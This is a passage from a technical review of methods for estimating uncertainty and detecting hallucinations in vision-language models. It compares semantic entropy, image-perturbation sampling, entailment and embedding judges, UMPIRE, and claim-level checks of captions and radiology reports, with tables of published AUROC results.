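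| Model | Semantic entropy | Answer length alone | Best sampling score, length-corrected | Refusals on poor photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% |

Plain sampling clearly responds to a bad picture in models that seldom refuse. It is hard to tell whether it does in Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the corrected figure ranges from 0.51 to 0.73 depending on the correction method.

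Wang and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy detects wrong answers. They took computer-generated scenes of simple objects and degraded the images with blur, noise, missing pixels and similar damage, or in a few cases scrambled the question's wording. Among questions that a model had answered correctly before the change, plain semantic entropy computed on the altered input separated the answers that became wrong from those that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.72. Many errors caused by a degraded image therefore show up as disagreement among the sampled answers.

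This does not refute Ta and colleagues, whose argument concerns images that a model confidently misreads. Blurred labels and misleading photographs may be different problems, with only misleading photographs requiring added image noise.

VL-Uncertainty again brought no benefit. Wang and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy on the unaltered input, using five answers, the same sampler and the same judge for both methods. Across five models and three sources of uncertainty (a poor image, a poor question, or a mismatch between the two), VL-Uncertainty did worse in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly by a few hundredths.

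### Why the results disagree

The choice of images explains some of the conflict, because Ta and colleagues found several of their largest gains on images designed to mislead, and Seifi and colleagues used none. But noise still added at least 0.04 in the only experiments that isolate its effect on semantic entropy, which used ordinary photographs from A-OKVQA.

The number of model calls cannot explain that result either, because both conditions used ten samples. The number of calls matters mainly for UniVRSE and perhaps for VASE.

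Model size is also unlikely to be the cause. Qwen3-VL-8B appears in both studies. On A-OKVQA, noise raised its semantic entropy score from 0.747 to 0.788. For the same model, Seifi and colleagues found that VASE did better than ten-sample semantic entropy on two question sets and worse on three. They also split their long-answer results by model size, and the difference between VASE and semantic entropy was at most 0.01 for small, medium and large models.

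The strength of the alteration is a more likely explanation. Seifi and colleagues used the same slight blur as VL-Uncertainty, with a radius of around 1, presumably in pixels. A blur that small may disappear when the model resizes the picture, leaving the samples no more varied than before. Ta and colleagues used a blur radius of 1% of the image size, or about 6 pixels on a photograph 640 pixels wide, which raised the prototype score by about 0.04 on both Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. Small rotations and shifts brought a gain of 0.05 on Qwen2.5-VL but none on Gemma 3, and UniVRSE's mild changes had no effect. Wang and colleagues likewise found that recompressing an image, trimming its edges or changing its brightness by 10% hardly affected their sampling-based scores.

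Ta and colleagues tested noise with standard deviations from 20 to 500 and got the best results at 20. They didn't test weaker noise, so the lower limit of the useful range is unknown. Oddly, the AUROC fell only slightly at 500, even though noise that strong turns most pixels pure black or white on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the method works by exploring readings close to the original picture, such heavy noise should have made it fail.

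The choice of judge, the model that compares answers, may matter as much as the noise. Ta and colleagues replaced their DeBERTa judge with a simpler comparison of sentence embeddings, and the score for visual semantic entropy on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.783 to 0.685, below that of plain semantic entropy in the main results. Seifi and colleagues tried only one judge. If many of its clusters on free-text questions differ only in phrasing, they could hide the extra disagreement that an altered image produces.

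Wang and colleagues' results show how far such details can shift a score. With Qwen2.5-VL and the same poor photographs, semantic entropy scored 0.85 in their main run and 0.65 in their comparison with VL-Uncertainty. The two runs differed in judge, sample count, temperature, answer length and cluster weighting, so the gap of 0.20 can't be attributed to any one of these. But it is several times the size of the effect that Ta and colleagues and Seifi and colleagues disagree about.

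### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies reports a direct measure of whether noise exposes errors that plain sampling misses. A higher AUROC does not prove that it does, because the gain can come from better ranking of answers that already varied. A direct test would start with questions on which a model gives the same answer in all of, say, twenty samples from the original image. On these questions, plain semantic entropy is no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

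The experimenter would then draw twenty more answers to each question, four from each of five noisy copies of the image. Suppose the noise produces disagreement on 30% of the unanimous wrong answers and 10% of the unanimous right ones. If the score is whether the new answers disagree, the AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.60, and the experimenter can detect some errors that plain sampling missed. If the noise produces disagreement on 20% of both, the AUROC stays at 0.5 and the noise has only made the model less consistent. Drawing four answers per copy would also let the experimenter separate the effect of the noise from random word choice.

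A fair test needs two controls, each with the same number of answers as the varied images. The first is twenty more samples from the original image at the same temperature, since some questions with unanimous answers will get a different answer by chance. The second is twenty samples at a higher temperature, to check whether any added randomness works as well as varying the image. The same two judges should group all the answers. The image noise should range from well below a standard deviation of 20 to well above it, and the level should be chosen on separate questions.

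A-OKVQA would cover ordinary pictures, VILP would cover misleading ones, and MM-Vet would add a benchmark that both studies used. Qwen3-VL-8B is an obvious first model, along with a larger one. If noise beats both controls only on VILP, the misleading pictures explain the conflict. If it also beats them on A-OKVQA, but only above a certain strength, Seifi and colleagues' blur was probably too weak. If the higher temperature does as well as noise on all three datasets, there is no reason to alter the image.

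## Does the judge of sameness need to see the image?

When Ta and colleagues replaced the judge in visual semantic entropy with a simpler one, AUROC fell by about 0.10, more than it had gained from image noise. Most studies still use a text-only model as the judge, commonly DeBERTa or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the answers are compared without the image they describe.

### Where a text-only judge goes wrong

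The image is most useful to the judge for working out what words refer to. Suppose a photograph shows several men at a bus stop, and the question is who is holding the umbrella. "The man on the left" and "the man in red" may be the same person, but the words alone don't show whether they are. A text-only judge finds no entailment in either direction and puts the answers in separate clusters, so the model looks uncertain even if all its answers refer to the same man.

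Answers can also differ in their level of detail. The strict rule treats "golden retriever" and "dog" as different answers, as it does "a small pouch" and "pouch". Seeing the image doesn't help much here, because "dog" is less specific even when the animal is plainly a golden retriever. Whether the difference matters depends on the question. The two answers agree if the question is what animal is in the picture, but "dog" barely answers a question about the breed. A text-only judge can handle this if it receives the question and an instruction to ignore detail that the question doesn't ask for.

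Very short answers are hard to compare because they are fragments that mean little without the question. Gautam and colleagues describe a case where Qwen2.5-VL was asked whether a scan showed any abnormality within the lung tissue. The correct answer was no, and all 21 of the model's answers amounted to no. Ten came from the original image at a high temperature, ten from distorted copies, and one from the original at a low temperature. Their entailment judge still split the answers into clusters of nine and twelve. It put "No" and "No evident abnormalities" in one cluster and "No visible abnormalities" in the other.

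A second judge, which compares sentence embeddings, split the same answers into ten clusters. Over all 21 answers, the discrete entropy is 0.68 nats with the first judge and just under 2 nats with the second. It should be zero because the answers all agree, and a reader can tell that from the question without seeing the scan.

### Entailment or embeddings

The example comes from a broader comparison of the two kinds of judge. A sentence encoder turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that the vectors of texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The embedding judge links two answers if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a threshold, and each connected group of answers becomes a cluster. Gautam and colleagues chose the threshold, between 0.80 and 0.99, to give the highest AUROC on labelled questions. They did not tune the entailment judge, a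 large version of DeBERTa, in this way, so the comparison, if anything, favours embeddings.

The experiments used 451 radiology questions from VQA-RAD and 500 questions from KvasirVQA-x1 about images from inside the digestive tract. Each of three vision-language models answered in four styles: a bare label, a short phrase, an answer "as concise as possible", and a single sentence. The judges compared the answers with and without the question attached. The table averages the published AUROC scores for semantic entropy over these eight settings.

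| Model | VQA-RAD: entailment / embeddings | KvasirVQA-x1: entailment / embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.741 / 0.705 | 0.775 / 0.677 |
| Med-Gemma | 0.676 / 0.670 | 0.622 / 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.744 / 0.692 | 0.820 / 0.820 |

Entailment did better than embeddings in 35 of the 48 comparisons and averaged 0.73 overall, against 0.70. The difference depended on the length of the answers. Both judges averaged 0.70 on bare labels, but on single sentences entailment led in all twelve comparisons and averaged 0.73, against 0.68 for embeddings. In one setting the gap reached 0.14, more than most of the gains that researchers have reported from altering the image.

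Another example from Gautam and colleagues suggests why embeddings do badly on sentences. Asked which lobe of the brain contained a lesion, Qwen2.5-VL gave answers such as "The lesion appears to be located in the left frontal lobe" and the same sentence with "right" or "parietal" substituted. These sentences share nearly all their words, and the embedding judge put most of them in one cluster, including both left and right answers. The correct answer was the right frontal lobe, so this grouping hid a real disagreement. The entailment judge kept left and right apart, but it also separated two sentences that both placed the lesion in the left parietal lobe and differed only in the word "located". Gautam and colleagues picked both examples as extreme cases, so errors this bad may be rare.

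They advise attaching the question when answers are bare labels, but their scores for semantic entropy don't support this. With the entailment judge, labels averaged 0.698 with the question and 0.706 without it. Attaching the question improved the average for short phrases from 0.727 to 0.755 and made almost no difference for longer answers. A judge may therefore need both the question and instructions on how to use it, which a small entailment model can't follow.

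### What the image should settle

A vision-language model could act as the judge and look at the picture along with the answers. The obvious way to do this is to treat the image as a further premise. Two answers $a$ and $b$ to a question $q$ about an image $v$ would then share a cluster if

$$(v, q, a) \models b \quad\text{and}\quad (v, q, b) \models a$$

where $\models$ means "entails". But if $b$ is true of the picture, the picture already entails it, whatever $a$ may be. All true answers therefore become equivalent. False answers do too if the judge follows strict logic, in which contradictory premises entail everything. A false answer contradicts the picture, so the two together entail every other answer. There are then at most two clusters, one for true answers and one for false ones, and the judge of sameness has become a fact-checker.

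This makes entropy a poor uncertainty score, because ten different wrong answers would all fall into the cluster of false answers and give an entropy of zero, the same as ten right answers. A real judge would probably apply the logic less literally, and might keep different wrong answers apart because they contradict each other, but it would still merge true answers that have nothing in common. If a judge could reliably tell true answers from false ones, sampling would be unnecessary, since the judge could check the answer that the user sees.

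A narrower rule avoids this by using the image only to settle what the words refer to. (The definition is a proposal and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.) Let $r_v(a)$ be the answer $a$ after the judge has replaced each description that picks out a particular thing in the image with a label for that thing, such as "person 1". Two answers are equivalent relative to the image if

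$$(q, r_v(a)) \models r_v(b) \quad\text{and}\quad (q, r_v(b)) \models r_v(a)$$

The image affects only the labels. Once the labels are in place, a text-only model can do the comparison by checking entailment in both directions, as usual.

Suppose a picture shows four men at a bus stop, and the man on the left is wearing red. When asked who is holding the umbrella, a model answers "the man on the left" four times, "the man in red" three times, "the man in blue" twice and "the man with the hat" once. The man in blue and the man with the hat are different people, and the man in blue has the umbrella. When asked what is on a crowded desk in another picture, the model answers "a lamp" four times, "a mug" three times and "a keyboard" three times, all correctly. The table shows the cluster sizes and the entropy in nats under each rule.

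| What the judge uses the image for | Who is holding the umbrella? | What is on the desk? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 3, 2, 1 (1.28) | 4, 3, 3 (1.09) |
| Reference only | 7, 2, 1 (0.80) | 4, 3, 3 (1.09) |
| A full premise | 8, 2 (0.50) | 10 (0) |

Using the image only to settle which man each answer refers to merges the two descriptions of the man in red and keeps the real disagreement. Using the image as a full premise groups the answer "the man with the hat" with "the man in red", because neither man has the umbrella and both answers are false. If the fourth man had been holding it, all ten answers would have been wrong and grouped together, and the entropy would have been zero.

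On the desk question, the full premise removes a false alarm that the narrower rule leaves. That is an advantage, but the judge gets it by checking every answer against the picture. Asking a question that has only one right answer avoids the false alarm with less work.

The narrower rule can also fail. Suppose a model answers "pouch" in some samples and "bag" in others. Both words refer to the same object in the woman's hand, so replacing both with "object 1" would erase the disagreement. The judge must therefore never replace words with a label if doing so removes the information the question asks for. A label such as "person 1" still answers "Who is holding the umbrella?" because it identifies the person, but "object 1" doesn't answer "What is she carrying?" because it leaves out what kind of thing the object is.

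The judge should also leave descriptions that fit nothing in the picture as they are. If nobody at the bus stop is wearing red, "the man in red" is evidence that the model has misread the scene. A charitable judge might interpret it as the man in orange, which would hide the error.

Methods that sample from altered images complicate the rule further. A crop can remove the person on the left, and a mirror image moves that person to the right. The judge would have to interpret each answer using the copy it describes, then match people across copies.

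### When the judge misreads the picture too

A judge that sees the image may misread it in the same way as the model under test, especially if the two are the same model or come from the same family. A text-only judge avoids this problem, though it still makes mistakes about language.

Suppose the man in red is on the right, but both the model and the judge tend to place him on the left. The model answers "the man on the left" six times and "the man in red" four times. These are different people, so the entropy should be 0.67, but the judge treats them as the same person and merges the clusters, which makes the entropy zero. The judge can also make the opposite error. If both descriptions fit one man and the judge misses the match, it puts the model's consistent answers in separate clusters, and the result is no better than with a text-only judge.

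Wrongly merging answers is worse, because it makes answers that varied look like a self-consistent error. A judge from another model family should make this less likely, for the same reason that Tan and colleagues used a second model to detect repeated errors.

### How often the picture changes the verdict

Well before anyone sampled answers from vision-language models, researchers asked whether images help in judging entailment. In *Grounded Textual Entailment*, Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018) took a large collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The first sentence of each pair was originally a photo caption, so they added the photos back, producing about 565,000 pairs with images.

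They then checked by hand whether the labels on a sample of 527 test pairs still held once a person could see the image. With the image, 31% of the neutral labels changed, but only about 1% of the entailments and 1% of the contradictions did. In one example, the sentences are "People trying to get warm" and "People are outside on a chilly day". Neither sentence implies or rules out the other, but a photograph of the scene can show that both are true.

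In a neutral pair, the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true. When the image is used as a full premise, it often settles whether the second is true. This matters for semantic entropy because many different answers to a visual question, such as "a lamp" and "a mug", are neutral towards each other, and that verdict keeps them in separate clusters.

The models of the time gained little from the pictures. On the harder part of the test set, Vu and colleagues raised their best model's accuracy from 72.6% to 73.8% by adding the image. When they replaced each photograph with the least similar one in the test set, accuracy was still 73.1%, so nearly half the gain did not depend on having the right picture. A simpler model did worse with images. In a follow-up, *Visually grounded generation of entailments from premises*, Jafaritazehjani, Gatt and Tanti (2019) had models write entailed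 sentences instead of judging them. People did not rate the sentences significantly higher when the model had used the picture along with the caption.

These networks are far weaker than current ones, so a more recent benchmark gives better evidence on whether the judge needs the image. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and plasmid maps. Ten models answered each question three times. GPT-5-mini, given only the text, compared each answer with a reference answer and was told not to solve the question itself. If it could not decide without the image, it flagged the case and judged it again with the image attached.

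Well under 1% of the judge's calls needed this second step, or fewer than about 48 of 4,830 answers. In the typical case, the correct answer was the name of a sample, the model's answer was the gel lane where that sample ran, and only the image showed which lane held which sample. The prompt for the second step allowed the judge to use the image only to resolve such differences in labelling, which is close to the narrower rule above.

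The text-only judge itself had to identify the cases that required the image, so it could have missed some. Missed cases can't have been common, though, because the judge agreed with human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 answers.

The result applies only partly to semantic entropy. The benchmark compares each answer with one reference answer, while ten samples form 45 pairs. If judging sameness required the image for 1% of pairs, independently of one another, about 36% of questions would contain at least one such pair. These pairs would probably be concentrated in a few questions, and ten samples from one model are more likely to use the same labels than a model and a human expert are. However, the benchmark's questions were written to have short, unambiguous answers. Answers to questions about people in a crowd can describe the same person in many more ways.

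A judge that can read images may still not be accurate enough. Song, Park and Kim (2026), in *MAVIS*, needed models to check whether a text or image document supports a given fact, so they compared several on a small set they had labelled themselves. They scored each model by F1, which is 100 when the model finds every supporting document and no others.

| Model | Reads | F1 on text documents | F1 on image documents |
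|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 (184 million parameters) | Text | 41.4 | – |
| FlanT5Verifier (11 billion) | Text | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | Text | 53.7 | – |
| OFA-VE (470 million) | Images | – | 23.1 |
| SkyworkVLReward (8 billion) | Images | – | 50.1 |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | Both | 45.0 | 49.6 |

The model that reads both kinds of document scored almost nine points lower on text than the text-only Qwen3. Switching to a judge that can process images may therefore reduce accuracy in comparing wording, which is most of the judge's task. Checking support is harder than deciding whether two short answers match, so the low scores don't mean that any of these models would be a poor judge of sameness.

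Song and colleagues also found that models use images less when they also have text. When given five image documents, GPT-4o used 58% of them in its answer, but when one text document was added, it used 26% of them. A judge that receives an image along with two written answers may likewise rely on the words and hardly use the image.

The direct test would compare a text-only judge with one that sees the image, using the same sampled answers for both, but none of the studies discussed here runs it. Gautam and colleagues have released their sampled answers and labels, so anyone could regroup the answers with a vision-language model and recompute the AUROC without drawing new samples. But medical questions seldom require the judge to tell several people or objects apart, so a fair test would also need photographs that do. It should include one judge that uses the image only to work out what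 the answers refer to and another that treats it as a full premise. If only the second raises the AUROC, the gain probably comes from fact-checking.

### Measuring spread without a judge

The methods below compare answers through their embeddings instead of deciding which ones match, and two of them don't use an entailment judge. Kernel language entropy replaces clusters with a graph but still needs the judge's judgments, and visual semantic entropy has to form clusters before it measures distances between prototypes.

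Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, take the embeddings from the vision-language model itself. For each of $k$ sampled answers, they read out the model's internal vector at the token that ends the answer and scale it to length 1. The score is

$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det\!\left(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the $k$ vectors, $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to answer $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite when answers coincide. The weight $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and setting it requires no labelled answers.

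The first term measures the volume that the vectors span. If two answers' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the determinant is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 0.19, and the term is −0.42. At a similarity of 0.1, the determinant is 0.99 and the term is about zero. The score therefore falls gradually as answers become more similar, with no threshold for counting them as the same.

The second term estimates the chance that two random answers have different wording. In the earlier example with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", this chance is 0.58. Like the entropy over strings, it would be the same if the three answers named different cities. The volume has to distinguish these two cases, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" should lie close together.

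The table gives AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-13B on five sets of visual questions. Eigenscore is an older method for text that measures only the spread of a model's internal vectors.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Eigenscore | UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.835 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
| OK-VQA | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.750 |
| AdVQA | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.780 |
| MathVista | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.820 |
| VQA-RAD | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.800 |

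UMPIRE averages 0.80 and semantic entropy 0.77. Part of the gain comes from UMPIRE's second term, which doesn't compare meanings. The paper credits that term with much of the method's ability to rank right and wrong answers. But Eigenscore has no such term and still averages 0.79. In Gautam and colleagues' results, by contrast, embeddings did worse than entailment. Their embeddings came from a separate text encoder, and they applied a threshold to the similarities, while Eigenscore and UMPIRE use the model's own vectors and keep the full range of distances.

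Since the model computes these vectors with the image in its input, they could reflect what "the man in red" refers to. A test in the UMPIRE paper suggests that they reflect little of the image. The test kept the answers fixed and recomputed each score after adding noise to the image, blacking it out or removing it. The AUROC of UMPIRE and semantic entropy fell, presumably because both use the answers' probabilities, which depend on the image. Eigenscore's AUROC hardly changed, so the spread of the vectors was about as informative without the image as with it. The vectors therefore probably did not reflect what such phrases refer to in the image.

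Beyond the sampling, UMPIRE takes less than a millisecond per question, while the methods that rely on external models take up to about nine seconds. It needs the model's internal states, but for a closed model, a smaller open one can process the answers instead. With various stand-ins for LLaVA, the AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.875, compared with 0.876 for LLaVA's own vectors. Like semantic entropy, UMPIRE misses wrong answers that a model repeats with high probability, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge, because both of its terms are then low.

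Semantic Gaussian Process Uncertainty learns from labelled examples how to interpret the spread of answers. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, embed each answer with a separate text encoder, build a table of similarities between all pairs of answers, and compute its eigenvalues. If the encoder gave a similarity of 1 to answers with the same meaning and 0 to all others, the nonzero eigenvalues would be the cluster sizes. Seven answers of "pouch" or "a small pouch", two of "bag" and one of "pocket" would yield 7, 2 and 1, followed by seven zeros.

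Real encoders measure similarity with some error. Hoche and colleagues prove that if no similarity among $N$ answers is off by more than $\epsilon$, no eigenvalue moves by more than $\epsilon\sqrt{N(N-1)}$. For ten answers and errors of up to 0.1, that limit is 0.95, about as much as one answer contributes. They pass the eigenvalues to a Gaussian process classifier instead of computing an entropy from them. This statistical model predicts whether the answers are correct and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

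They tested it on six models and eight sets of visual and text-only questions, and it had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared. It remained effective with only 200 labelled examples and could be applied to new models without retraining. The labels give it an advantage over semantic entropy, which uses none. The classifier can learn from the labels how often unanimous answers are wrong, but not which ones, because ten identical answers always produce the same eigenvalues. The text encoder also can't detect that two descriptions refer to the same man.

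An encoder that handles both images and text could in principle take the image into account when judging whether two answers mean the same thing. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) uses an encoder that places text, images, audio and video in a single space, but for a different purpose. The method splits the model's written reasoning into steps and measures how close each step is to the nearest non-text input, how smoothly the reasoning moves from step to step, and whether it approaches the answer. It still relies on a language model to group the final answers by meaning.

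The scores then serve as weights in a vote. If answer $j$ has weight $c_j$, the confidence in a meaning is the total weight of the answers with that meaning divided by the total weight of all answers. Suppose four of six answers are "pouch" with a weight of 0.5 each, and two are "bag" with a weight of 0.8 each. The confidence in "pouch" falls from 0.67 without weights to 0.56 with them, because the reasoning behind "bag" matches the picture better. The weighting is a mild form of fact-checking, but it happens after the grouping and doesn't affect which answers count as the same.

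Ghinassi and colleagues report small gains over the plain agreement score, consistent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and mixed for MiniCPM-o 4.5, an open model. Their scores were largely redundant, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, so combining them added little over using one. When all six sampled answers agree, the weights cancel and the confidence is 1, even if none of the reasoning matches the picture.

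## What should be compared in a long caption: the whole text or each claim?

Most of the answers these judges compare are a few words or one sentence long. A caption can be a paragraph long, and two accurate captions of the same picture rarely contain the same details. If the judge compares whole captions, a model will look uncertain even when everything it wrote is true.

### Why two captions almost never match

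Suppose a photograph shows ten objects, and every caption mentions each of them with a probability of 0.7, independently of the rest. Two captions agree about an object if both mention it or both leave it out. The probability of that is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, so the probability that they name exactly the same objects is

$$0.58^{10} \approx 0.0043$$

or about 0.4%. The strict rule puts two captions in one cluster only in this case. Ten captions form 45 pairs, so at least 80% of the time no pair matches. Every caption then has its own cluster, and the entropy is at its maximum of 2.30 nats. A single matching pair lowers it only to 2.16.

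Real captions are less random than this, since some objects are hard to leave out. If each object has a 0.9 probability of being mentioned, two captions match 14% of the time. But captions also describe colours, numbers and positions, and they can differ on any of these too.

All ten objects are in the picture, so every caption so far is true. Suppose the model also adds an umbrella that isn't there to half of the captions. The entropy can barely rise, and even if it rose, it wouldn't identify the umbrella as the error. *ALOHa* (2024), a paper on measuring hallucination in captions, calls a measure localizable if it can indicate which object is hallucinated, which a single entropy for a whole caption can't do.

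A looser judge helps with the first problem but not the second. Under Farquhar and colleagues' looser rule, entailment in one direction is enough for two captions to match. A caption that lists more objects entails one that lists fewer, so about 19% of pairs match instead of 0.4%. But the rule also merges a caption containing the invented umbrella with an otherwise identical one that omits it, so the method misses the only disagreement worth finding.

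### Why entropy still ranks long answers fairly well

In Seifi and colleagues' study, whole-text entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.72 on long answers, about the same as on short ones, although the argument above suggests it should be nearly useless on long answers.

The judge probably accounts for some of this. If every long answer had formed its own cluster, the discrete entropy would have been the same for every question and its AUROC would have been 0.5. The study used the likelihood form, which can still vary in that case, but averaging the probabilities per token makes the cluster weights fairly even. So the judge must have merged many answers that differed in detail. Merging is useful when a question has a main point, but a caption has no such point. Ten detailed answers to "What is she carrying?" may differ about the woman's coat and still agree on the pouch, so if the judge ignores the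 coat, the entropy measures the disagreement that matters.

The labels may matter as much, because one false detail could make a whole answer count as wrong. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims contains an error 14% of the time and one with 20 claims 46% of the time. A crowded picture leads to more claims and gives the samples more ways to differ. Entropy could then rank whole answers tolerably well by separating crowded pictures from simple ones, without any information about which claim is false. Comparing how well entropy and answer length predict errors would test this.

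The average AUROC of 0.72 over twelve models is too far above 0.5 to be due to chance, even though the test sets are small. One of the two sets, LLaVA-Bench, has 60 tasks, so a single model's AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.13 if half of its answers are wrong.

Papers also use "long" for texts of very different lengths. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls a text model's answers long-form when they are one brief but complete sentence, so good results on such answers are weak evidence that a method works on paragraphs.

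### Turning a paragraph into questions

Researchers who want to know which part of a text is wrong have to compare smaller units. An obvious way is to have the model rewrite each sentence several times, given the text before it, and compare the versions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this often fails, because one version of the next sentence in a biography may be about the person's family and another about their profession. The model is then uncertain about the order of the facts, which has no bearing on whether they are true. Their own method fixes the subject first:

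1. A language model splits the paragraph into claims, each of them a single checkable statement.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim would answer. The instructions rule out yes-or-no questions and any use of the specific facts in the claim.
3. The model that wrote the paragraph answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It sees the text that came before the claim.
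4. The three answers and the original claim form clusters under the looser rule, and the method computes their discrete semantic entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

If more than half of the answers to a question are refusals, such as "unknown" or "not available", the method assigns the maximum entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on text only. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without showing it the sampled answers. Asking with the sampled answers did slightly better than semantic entropy once the most uncertain fifth of the claims had been set aside. The researchers agreed with every split the model made in dividing the biographies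 into claims. They trace most of the method's errors to the questions, which were sometimes poorly targeted or missed an obvious aspect of the claim.

Adding the claim to the answers ties the score to what the model originally wrote, but the entropy can be the same whether most of the new answers support the claim or all of them contradict it. If all three new answers contradict the claim and agree with one another, the clusters have sizes 3 and 1, and the entropy is 0.56. If two answers support the claim and one doesn't, the sizes and the entropy are the same. The agreement score distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.67 in the second.

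Questions with several right answers are a bigger problem for images than for biographies. A person has only one date of birth, but a woman at a bus stop may be holding both an umbrella and a phone. Asking what she is holding could then flag a true claim about the umbrella, because some answers may name the phone instead.

### Claims in generated reports

UniVRSE, Liao and colleagues' extension of VASE, applies the same idea to medical reports that a model writes from an image. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, splits the report into claims and writes one question for each, worded so that the claim is the expected answer. The method then treats each question as an ordinary visual question and computes the claim's VASE score from twenty answers, as before.

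To label the claims, DeepSeek-V3 also splits the reference report that accompanies the image in the dataset. It then compares the two lists and marks each generated claim as matched, hallucinated or extraneous. Liao and colleagues used two chest X-ray datasets, with 234 test cases in CheXpertPlus and 590 in IU-Xray. The table gives the AUROC for separating hallucinated claims from others. The agreement column shows results for RadFlag, a version of the agreement score.

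| Model and reports | Agreement | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, CheXpertPlus | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.590 |
| MedGemma, IU-Xray | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.631 |
| LLaVA-Med, CheXpertPlus | 0.557 | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| LLaVA-Med, IU-Xray | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.781 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, CheXpertPlus | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.617 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision, IU-Xray | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.817 |

UniVRSE scores higher than semantic entropy in every comparison, by 0.025 on average. The scores depend far more on the model and the reports than on which of the two methods is used. With HuatuoGPT-Vision, semantic entropy ranks claims well on one collection and only slightly better than chance on the other. The table has no scores for whole reports, so it doesn't show whether splitting them into claims improves detection.

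The labels are less reliable than they look because two of their definitions overlap. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference report contradicts it or doesn't support it, and as extraneous if it adds something the report doesn't mention. The published figures are consistent with a test that left out the extraneous claims. If so, the test skipped 44% to 51% of what MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision wrote, including any true details missing from the reference report. For LLaVA-Med, only 3% to 4% of claims matched the reference, so its AUROC depends on very few correct claims.

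UniVRSE also omits a safeguard from Farquhar and colleagues' method, which includes the original claim in the calculation. UniVRSE's formula uses only the new answers. If all twenty new answers contradict a report's claim that something is present, the score is still zero because the answers agree with each other. Comparing them with the claim would expose the contradiction without generating more answers.

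### Left out or denied?

Another approach is to skip the questions and check each claim against other captions of the same picture, as *SelfCheckGPT* does for text. But a caption that doesn't support a claim doesn't necessarily contradict it. If the claim is that someone has an umbrella, a caption saying that nobody has one contradicts it, while a caption that doesn't mention umbrellas may only mean that the model wrote about something else.

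Suppose a caption of a bus stop mentions a bench, an umbrella and a litter bin, and only the bench is really there. The model writes ten more captions and then answers a direct question about each object ten times. (The counts are invented.)

| Object | In the picture? | Captions that mention it | Captions that deny it | Captions that omit it | "Yes" when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
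| Bench | Yes | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Umbrella | No | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Litter bin | No | 3 | 0 | 7 | 9 of 10 |

All three objects have an agreement score of 0.3, so the score doesn't separate the real bench from the invented umbrella and bin. Ignoring the captions that omit an object helps only a little, because the umbrella's score becomes 0.75 but the bin and the bench both get 1. Captions seldom list what isn't in a picture, so denials are too rare to rely on.

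Direct questions make the model give a definite answer about each object. The answers confirm the bench and show that the umbrella was hallucinated, but they fail to flag the bin. The question itself mentions a bin, and a bin at a bus stop is plausible enough for the model to answer that it is there.

Evaluation can also go wrong when a caption says that something is absent. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, examined CHAIR, a widely used program that compares the object words in a caption with a list of what the picture contains. CHAIR treats any object word as a claim that the object is there, so a caption that says there are no cars counts as hallucinating a car.

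### Checking traffic scenes against other captions

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested checking captions against each other on 500 images from a car's front camera in the Waymo Open Dataset. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V each described every image three times, in short sentences such as "There are cars." Human annotators marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. Each model then compared each of its sentences with its other two captions of the same image, answering yes or no to whether each caption supported the sentence.

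The following figures come from the published error rates, some of them by calculation:

| | GPT-4o | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences correct before the check | 99.6% | 87% |
| False sentences that the check rejected | 41% | 25% |
| True sentences that the check rejected | 9% | 11% |
| Rejected sentences that were really false | 2% | 25% |
| Sentences correct after the check | 99.7% | 89% |

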